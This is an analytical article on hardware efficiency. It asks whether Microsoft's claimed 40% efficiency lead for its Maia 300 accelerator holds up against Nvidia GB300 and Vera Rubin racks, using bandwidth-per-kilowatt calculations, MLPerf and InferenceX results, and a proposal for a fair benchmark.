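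$$\text{throughput} = s \times \frac{B/s - W}{K} = \frac{B - sW}{K}$$

The term $sW$ is the bandwidth used to reread the weights. It is the same on both GPUs, but it is a much larger share of the slower one's bandwidth.

The next table applies this to a hypothetical model with 40 GB of weights per accelerator and 1 GB per conversation. It gives tokens per second per kilowatt of rack power, assuming 140 kW for GB300, 180 kW for Vera Rubin and 167 kW for Maia 300.

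| Tokens per second per user | GB300 | Vera Rubin | Maia 300 | Vera Rubin's gain over GB300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2,057 | 6,080 | 8,048 | 3.0 times |
| 150 | 1,029 | 5,280 | 6,898 | 5.1 times |
| 175 | 514 | 4,880 | 6,323 | 9.5 times |
| 192 | 165 | 4,608 | 5,932 | 28 times |

Raising the speed by 10%, from 175 to 192 tokens per second, almost triples Rubin's advantage. Rubin gets slightly worse at the higher speed, but the GB300 becomes nearly useless because rereading the weights takes up 7.68 of its 8 TB/s. At 200 tokens per second, rereading the weights would take up all 8 TB/s, so the GB300 couldn't serve any users and the ratio would be infinite.

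Something similar probably happened in the November test. The GB300 system handled 48 requests at a time on 48 GPUs, or one per GPU, while the Rubin system handled 1,024 on 32. When Nvidia compared the two systems at the same number of simultaneous requests, the gain per kilowatt across three models was 5 to 10 times.

Speed can't be the whole explanation, because the 30-fold and 11-fold results also come from different models and workloads. Agent sessions carry long histories. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes DeepSeek V4 runs in which the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. A system that can keep those histories in memory avoids processing them again, so memory capacity and software for reusing stored context can affect the result as much as bandwidth.

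Nvidia's ratios for an older pair of systems vary even more. Nvidia put GB300's gain per megawatt over the H200, a GPU from the Hopper generation before Blackwell, at up to 15 times on DeepSeek V4 Pro and roughly 80 times on Kimi K3. On an older test with prompts and replies of fixed length, the gain was up to 40 times. Quilici and colleagues explain that Hopper performs poorly on Kimi K3 because the model is so large and programmers have not focused on tuning the software for it. Part of the 80-fold gain therefore comes from Hopper being poorly suited to Kimi K3.

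### What each baseline would imply

Nvidia's ratios probably can't be combined with Microsoft's, because the result is implausible. If Maia 300's 40% lead is over GB300, and Vera Rubin is 10 to 30 times as efficient as GB300, then Rubin is 7 to 21 times as efficient as Maia 300. Microsoft would be planning to fill gigawatts of data centres with a chip far less efficient than Rubin, which it already has running.

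If the 40% lead is over Vera Rubin, the same method gives Maia 300 an efficiency 14 to 42 times that of GB300. Microsoft still buys GB300 racks, and it would probably have mentioned such a large advantage over its existing hardware.

Both results are artefacts of the multiplication. Ratios can be multiplied this way only when the system in the middle runs the same workload under the same conditions in both comparisons. In the table above, Maia 300 is 1.32 times as efficient as Vera Rubin at 100 tokens per second per user, and Vera Rubin is 28 times as efficient as GB300 at 192. Multiplying the two gives Maia 300 a 37-fold advantage over GB300, but its advantage in the model at 100 tokens per second per user is 3.9-fold. The multiplication works if both ratios come from the same row (1.32 × 2.96 ≈ 3.9).

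Real comparisons can differ in more ways than this one, and without Microsoft's test conditions, nobody can tell whether the 40% can be compared with any of Nvidia's figures.

Absolute numbers don't solve the problem either. CoreWeave's slide gave 80,000 tokens per second per megawatt for GB200, while the November test gave about 37,000 for the newer GB300. The lower figure doesn't show that the GB300 is less efficient, because the tests used different models and workloads. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-R1.

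Maia 300 has almost as much bandwidth per accelerator as Rubin, so it might show a lead over GB300 similar to Nvidia's 30-fold gain for Rubin at speeds where GB300 performs poorly. That gain therefore doesn't put Rubin far ahead of Maia 300. If Microsoft used GB300 and still found only 40%, it probably tested a workload that GB300 handles well, such as serving many users at slower speeds or processing long prompts.

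### Bandwidth per kilowatt

Hardware specifications provide a way to check the 40% figure without relying on benchmarks. A Maia 300 rack has about 10.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth per kilowatt, so a 40% lead in memory-limited work would point to a GPU rack with about 7.4 TB/s per kilowatt. The table shows how close each candidate comes to that figure.

| System | Rack power assumed | TB/s per kilowatt | Maia 300's lead |
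| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB300 NVL72 | 132 kW | 4.4 | 2.4 times |
| GB300 NVL72 | 140 kW | 4.1 | 2.5 times |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 180 kW | 7.8 | 1.3 times |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | 6.2 | 1.7 times |
| AMD Helios | 165 kW | 10.1 | 1.0 times |

Vera Rubin comes nearest to 1.4. The ratio would be exactly 1.4 at a rack power of 189 kW, or at 214 kW with the 1,580 TB/s that Nvidia was listing in August. Both values are within the range that Nvidia's own figures suggest. Microsoft could have used either specification, depending on when it made the estimate.

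GB300 fits the 40% figure less well. Maia 300 has about two and a half times as much bandwidth per kilowatt, so a lead of only 40% in decode would mean that it used its bandwidth less than 60% as effectively as GB300. That is possible for a new chip with immature software. But if Maia 300 matched the 56% of peak bandwidth that Maia 200 reached in Microsoft's matrix tests, GB300 would need to reach about 95% or more of its own peak.

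The 40% would also be easier to reconcile with Microsoft's claims for Maia 200 if it referred to Vera Rubin. A Maia 200 rack has about 5.3 TB/s per kilowatt if it draws the 63 kW estimated earlier. That is 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as GB300, which is in line with the 15% energy saving in Microsoft's August paper. But it is only about 0.7 times as much as Vera Rubin at 180 kW. So Maia 200 could have been more efficient than the GPUs in Microsoft's fleet and still be well behind those in the Maia 300 comparison.

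Vera Rubin is the best guess, but the evidence is only suggestive, and the answer changes if the comparison counts only the chips' power. At the 1 kW in Schilling's headline, Maia 300 has 18 TB/s per kilowatt, compared with 5.7 for GB300, 8.3 for Rubin and 13.6 for AMD's MI455X. That is 2.2 times Rubin's figure and 1.3 times AMD's, so AMD's chip is the closest match to 1.4. At the 950 W that Frontier reported for Maia 300, the ratio to AMD's chip is 1.39, which is as good a match as the one with Vera Rubin. This is probably a coincidence, because few Helios racks existed in October and AMD's power figure is a projection.

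The 40% could still refer to GB300 if it takes computing power into account. If Microsoft's "up to 36%" improvement over Maia 200 applies to four-bit arithmetic, a Maia 300 rack has about 7.9 petaflops per kilowatt, almost the same as GB300's 7.7 at 140 kW. Maia 300 would then have no advantage over GB300 in prefill and an advantage of up to 2.5 times in decode. If GB300 spends slightly more than half its time on prefill, the overall advantage would be 1.4 times, or 40%.

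Rubin is much stronger on this measure. Nvidia lists 35 petaflops per GPU for four-bit arithmetic without skipping zeros, which works out to 14 petaflops per kilowatt if the rack draws 180 kW and 11 if it draws 227 kW. Maia 300 would be roughly 30 to 45% behind in prefill, so a 40% lead over Vera Rubin is plausible only for work that is mostly decode.

The bandwidth check also leaves out SRAM, networks and software. A chip that keeps more data in SRAM can produce more tokens than you would expect from its bandwidth. Maia 300 may also benefit from linking 96 accelerators instead of 72, while Nvidia may benefit from its programmers' years of practice with large groups of GPUs.

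Actual power draw could matter as much as any of these. If each GPU drew 1.25 kW, as in the November test, a GB300 rack would use 90 kW and have 6.4 TB/s per kilowatt. Maia 300's lead would shrink from 2.5 to 1.6, but the comparison would be unfair because it uses the GB300's draw under a light load and Maia 300's maximum.

For Vera Rubin, the result also depends on whether Microsoft accounted for MaxLPS. If it didn't, an operator who used MaxLPS to install 40% more GPUs could erase Maia 300's entire lead, provided each GPU ran just as fast on its smaller share of the power.

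## How public tests could check the figures

Two public tests already measure the token throughput of GPU systems under published conditions, and both can relate it to power. The industry group MLCommons runs MLPerf Inference in dated rounds. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, originally called InferenceMAX, and repeats a test whenever the software or settings change.

### MLPerf Inference

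In MLPerf Inference, MLCommons sets the model, the questions and the required accuracy, and companies submit results from their own hardware. The language models listed in Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* include DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A vendor may use lower-precision number formats, but on DeepSeek-R1 its system must keep 99% of the model's 16-bit accuracy, according to Nvidia's results table. A similar rule would remove one doubt about Microsoft's 40% figure, because neither side could gain much speed by giving worse answers.

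Offline tests have no deadline, server tests have time limits, and interactive tests have stricter ones. In the April 2026 round (v6.0), Nvidia reported 2.49 million tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 in the offline test, 1.56 million in the server test and 0.25 million in the interactive test. Nvidia may have used fewer GPUs for the interactive result, so the stricter limits may not explain the whole tenfold drop from the offline result.

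Power measurement is optional. MLCommons added it in the v1.0 round, and AnandTech's *MLPerf Inference v1.0* explained that the reading covers the whole system, including memory, storage and losses in power delivery. About 800 results in that round included power data, most of them from one company, Krai. Testers take the readings with an external instrument. MLCommons tells them to find the right voltage and current ranges in a trial run and then lock them, because automatic range switching can spoil the measurement. *MLPerf Power* (2024) says the method covers systems from microwatts to megawatts, which would include a 167 kW rack.

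Vera Rubin first appeared in the September round, v6.1. Rißka's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports throughput gains of up to 2.5 and 3.7 times over GB300, and attributes much of the improvement to the higher power rating, 2,300 W per GPU against 1,400 W. Dividing by that increase gives gains of about 1.5 and 2.3 times per watt of rated GPU power, far below the 11 and 30 times per megawatt that Nvidia advertises from other tests.

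The gain on DeepSeek-R1 may be smaller still. Nvidia's table lists 1,183,327 tokens per second from 72 Rubin GPUs and 2,705,130 from 288 GB300s, or 16,435 and 9,393 per GPU. If both results come from the same scenario, Rubin is 1.75 times as fast per GPU but only 7% ahead per rated watt. Microsoft's choice of baseline between the two would then hardly matter in a per-watt comparison on work like this. Rubin ran as a preview, though, and its software still had room to improve.

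MLPerf results are only partly comparable, even though submitters follow common rules. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia, AMD and Intel chose different system sizes, models and scenarios for the April round.

### InferenceX

SemiAnalysis publishes the script, software version and log behind every InferenceX result, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat the run. *About InferenceX* lists more than 20 open models. The simpler tests use prompts and replies of fixed length, either 1,000 or 8,000 tokens.

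The other kind of test is AgentX, the replay of recorded coding sessions that Nvidia used for its 30-fold claim. A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes, and each replayed conversation gets a unique marker, which stops a system from speeding up by reusing context stored from an earlier replay. The text is synthetic, so AgentX can measure how fast a system replies, but testers need to check the quality of the answers separately.

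InferenceX results include tokens per second per megawatt and joules per token, and SemiAnalysis attaches power readings from the chips to each run. For one headline comparison, SemiAnalysis divided throughput by "all-in utility" megawatts, which should include power used by the rest of the data centre. Readers need to check which power measurement a chart uses, because chip sensors can't measure the power used by pumps, switches or host processors.

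In July 2026, independent testers Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) reported that engineering samples of Vera Rubin delivered 5.4 times GB200's performance per megawatt on DeepSeek-R1. The result from CoreWeave, an Nvidia customer, for the same model and GPU systems that month was 10 times. The two results differ by almost a factor of two, which is more than the 40% advantage Microsoft expects for Maia 300.

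### No results for Maia

Microsoft does not appear to have entered any Maia chip in either test. In *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, Kim reported accelerators only from AMD, Nvidia and Intel in the April round. Rißka named the same three companies in September. SemiAnalysis lists chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, and mentions Microsoft only as a supporter of the project.

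Maia 300 could be tested before it enters service in 2027. Nvidia submitted Vera Rubin to MLPerf as a preview, and SemiAnalysis published results from engineering samples. Maia 200 had been running in Microsoft's data centres since January, before results from either of the year's MLPerf rounds came out.

### Throughput against interactivity

Serving more users at once saves energy because they share each read of the model's weights. In the earlier example, with 100 GB of weights and 1 GB per conversation, a Maia 300 reads 6 GB for each token it produces with 20 users, but 1.5 GB with 188.

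For $n$ users, with weights $W$, a cache of size $K$ per conversation, memory bandwidth $B$ and power $P$, the two quantities are

$$\text{tokens per joule} = \frac{nB}{P(W+nK)} \qquad \text{tokens per second per user} = \frac{B}{W+nK}$$

As $n$ rises, tokens per joule increase towards a ceiling of $B/PK$, while each user's speed keeps falling. An operator can choose any point on this curve without changing the hardware.

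Published throughput can vary widely with the speed each user receives. In SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, one GPU configuration produces about 5,900 tokens per second per GPU when each user receives 25 tokens per second, but about 200 when each user receives 260. At an assumed 2 kW per GPU, throughput per megawatt falls from 2.95 million tokens per second to 100,000. If the GPUs drew half as much power at the faster setting because they had less work to do, throughput per megawatt would still fall about 15-fold.

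MLPerf Endpoints, the MLCommons test behind Nvidia's 11-fold gain, measures performance across the full range of loads. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) quotes two of the test's November results for Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, and nine in ten requests received their first token within 9.2 seconds. With five simultaneous requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, and nine in ten received their first token within 0.2 seconds.

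| System | Slower replies | Faster replies | Fall in throughput | Average speed increase that creates a 40% gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU configuration in InferenceX, per GPU | 5,900 at 25 tokens per second per user | 200 at 260 | 30 times | 26% |
| Vera Rubin in MLPerf Endpoints | 48,929 at 31.9 | 804 at 160.9 | 61 times | 14% |

The last column assumes that power stays the same and that each 1% increase in speed reduces throughput by a fixed percentage. Real curves are less regular, and the second row also assumes the same model and number of GPUs at both points, so the column gives only a sense of scale. If Microsoft had required replies 26% faster from the GPUs than from Maia 300, two equally efficient systems like the one in the first row would have appeared to differ in efficiency by 40%.

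"Interactivity" also has two meanings. SemiAnalysis normally uses it for the speed at which tokens arrive once a reply has started, but also publishes a version that includes the wait for the first token. A 400-token reply that starts after four seconds and then arrives at 100 tokens per second takes eight seconds. Its interactivity is 100 tokens per second by the first definition and about 50 by the second.

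The bandwidth formula becomes unreliable at the highest speeds. SemiAnalysis calculated that a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs has enough memory bandwidth to generate up to 3,047 tokens per second for a single user on GLM-5, a large open model, at four bits. Real systems were far slower, because starting and coordinating thousands of small programs on the GPUs also takes time. A Maia 300 curve could therefore fall faster than the chip's 18 TB/s of bandwidth suggests.

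### How software moves the baseline

In the six months to April 2026, Nvidia raised the MLPerf throughput of the same GB300 system by up to 2.7 times through software. By September, throughput had risen by up to another 1.6 times. Rißka reported that Intel gained up to 36% between the same two rounds on an unchanged setup, nearly as much as Microsoft's 40%.

Those are best cases. For DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia's largest GB300 result rose from 2,494,310 tokens per second in April to 2,705,130 in September. If both are offline results from 288 GPUs, as they appear to be, the gain was only 8%. Nvidia's programmers had already worked on that model for several rounds, so there was probably less left to improve.

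If the GPUs in Microsoft's comparison gain 8% in each of two further rounds before Maia 300 is widely deployed, and Microsoft's forecast for its own chip stays the same, the 40% lead would shrink to about 20%. A single improvement of 1.6 times would instead put Maia 300 behind by 12.5%. Microsoft hasn't said whether its estimate allows for future improvements in GPU software. Its own programmers will also be improving Maia's software over the same period.

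An old baseline can also make a new chip look better. Ibarra and colleagues found that Vera Rubin's lead over GB200 was larger when they used GB200 results from its first months in 2025. Newer software had since made GB200 faster, so part of the larger lead came from using results obtained with outdated software.

Some software improves only one end of the curve. TileRT, a program that keeps the whole decode process running on the GPUs instead of launching it in pieces, reached 340 tokens per second for one user on a B200 server. The fastest conventional result with the same eight-bit numbers was 113.6, on the newer B300. But TileRT could serve only one request at a time on each decode server, so its total throughput was low. With software like this, a GPU could overtake Maia 300 for users who want very fast replies while remaining behind it for everyone else.

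### What a fair test would need

A test of all three Maia 300 claims would need a full Maia 300 rack, a Maia 200 rack and at least one named GPU rack. Two useful GPU racks would be GB300 NVL72, which Microsoft already has in service, and Vera Rubin NVL72, which it could buy instead of Maia 300. The test would need full racks because the network connecting the chips affects how much inference each chip can deliver. Nexithon Technologies cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPUs with the same Blackwell Ultra silicon each deliver 1.9 times as much inference capacity when Nvidia connects 72 of them instead of eight.

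The testers would then have to agree on the following:

- **Models.** Two open models would be better than one. Kimi K3 would show how each rack handles a very large set of weights, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would show what happens when the KV cache is small.
- **Answer quality.** Each vendor could choose its own number format, as long as its system passed the same accuracy tests as the original model. This is a real concern: Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) found that 24 of 103 commercial services scored measurably below a reference copy of the model they offered.
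- **Context lengths.** Every system should receive the same prompts and produce replies of the same length. One set could come from long agent sessions and another from short chats. If separate racks do the prefill, their output and power belong in the result.
- **Reply speeds.** Testers should publish the whole curve, from many slow conversations to a few fast ones, using one definition of interactivity and a limit on the wait for the first token.
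- **Power.** A meter on the supply to each complete rack should run throughout the test. The power that the operator has to reserve for the rack should appear beside it.
- **Software.** Every result should state its software version and date. The testers should run all the racks within the same few weeks and allow techniques such as guessing tokens ahead on all of them or none.

Failed and late replies should not count as useful output. Engineers call the rate of requests that meet all their time limits "goodput". It can fall while total throughput is rising, because an overloaded system accepts more work than it can finish in time. A November scorecard from the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius counts only successful output and requires runs of at least eight hours.

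WEKA and Nebius also tested a single B300 server with and without shared storage for old conversation context. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding the storage produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour. The share of successful requests that received a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. Extra equipment can multiply the output per GPU-hour of the same GPUs, so a fair test would have to list that equipment as part of the system and count the power it uses.

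Testing every point on every curve for eight hours would take a long time. A practical compromise would be to run most points for 15 to 30 minutes, then repeat the test at one typical reply speed for eight hours to see whether the system slows down as stored context builds up.

The results would show how each of Microsoft's figures varies with reply speed. Dividing the Maia 300 curve by the Maia 200 curve at the same reply speed would check the sevenfold throughput claim. Including the metered power would check the 2.5-fold efficiency claim, and doing the same with the GPU curve would check the 40% claim. If Maia 300 led by 10% at 30 tokens per second and by 90% at 100, Microsoft could truthfully quote 40% at some speed in between, but buyers and investors would know how much the lead depended on the speed chosen.

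### Why Microsoft might not publish one

Nvidia and AMD publish test results partly to sell chips. Microsoft plans to use Maia mainly for its own services, so it has fewer buyers to persuade. Its customers pay for Copilot or for tokens from a model, and most of them care more about price and response speed than about the hardware.

A public test would also take engineers away from Microsoft's own work, because they would have to tune open models for Maia. The company's priorities include OpenAI's closed models, and the result might reveal little about how well the chip runs those. InferenceX requires published scripts and settings, which could expose some of Microsoft's methods. Absolute figures for tokens per megawatt would also reveal much more than a ratio against an unnamed GPU. They would help competitors estimate Microsoft's costs and show Nvidia, which still supplies many of Microsoft's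 chips, how good an alternative the company has.

Microsoft may also expect an unflattering result on standard models, especially if prefill takes much of the time. Its absence is only weak evidence of this, because other cloud companies are also absent. Kim reported that Google entered an earlier TPU in the MLPerf round of April 2025 but submitted none to the next two, even though it rents TPUs to outside customers. Google's newer TPU does appear on SemiAnalysis' list.

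OpenAI's decision to publish makes Microsoft's reasons less convincing. In August, it released InferenceX results for Jalapeño, a chip it designed for its own products, comparing systems at a matched user experience. SemiAnalysis ran the test with OpenAI's engineers in the lab. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Says Its Jalapeno Chip Beats Nvidia GB300*, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput, across three named models.

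One flaw in OpenAI's comparison is that it divided performance by each chip's rated power, which was 700 W for Jalapeño, although Jalapeño drew at most 550 W during the tests. Using 550 W for Jalapeño and the rated power for its rivals would raise its advantage to between 1.9 and 2.4 times, but that would be unfair if the rivals also drew less than their ratings. Outsiders can at least make this calculation because OpenAI named the models and gave both power figures.

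Microsoft could do the same with Maia 200 now, because it has the chips in production and also runs GB300 racks. Comparing the two on an InferenceX model would test Nadella's claim of up to 1.7 times the tokens per watt and provide a measured starting point for Maia 300's 2.5-fold gain.
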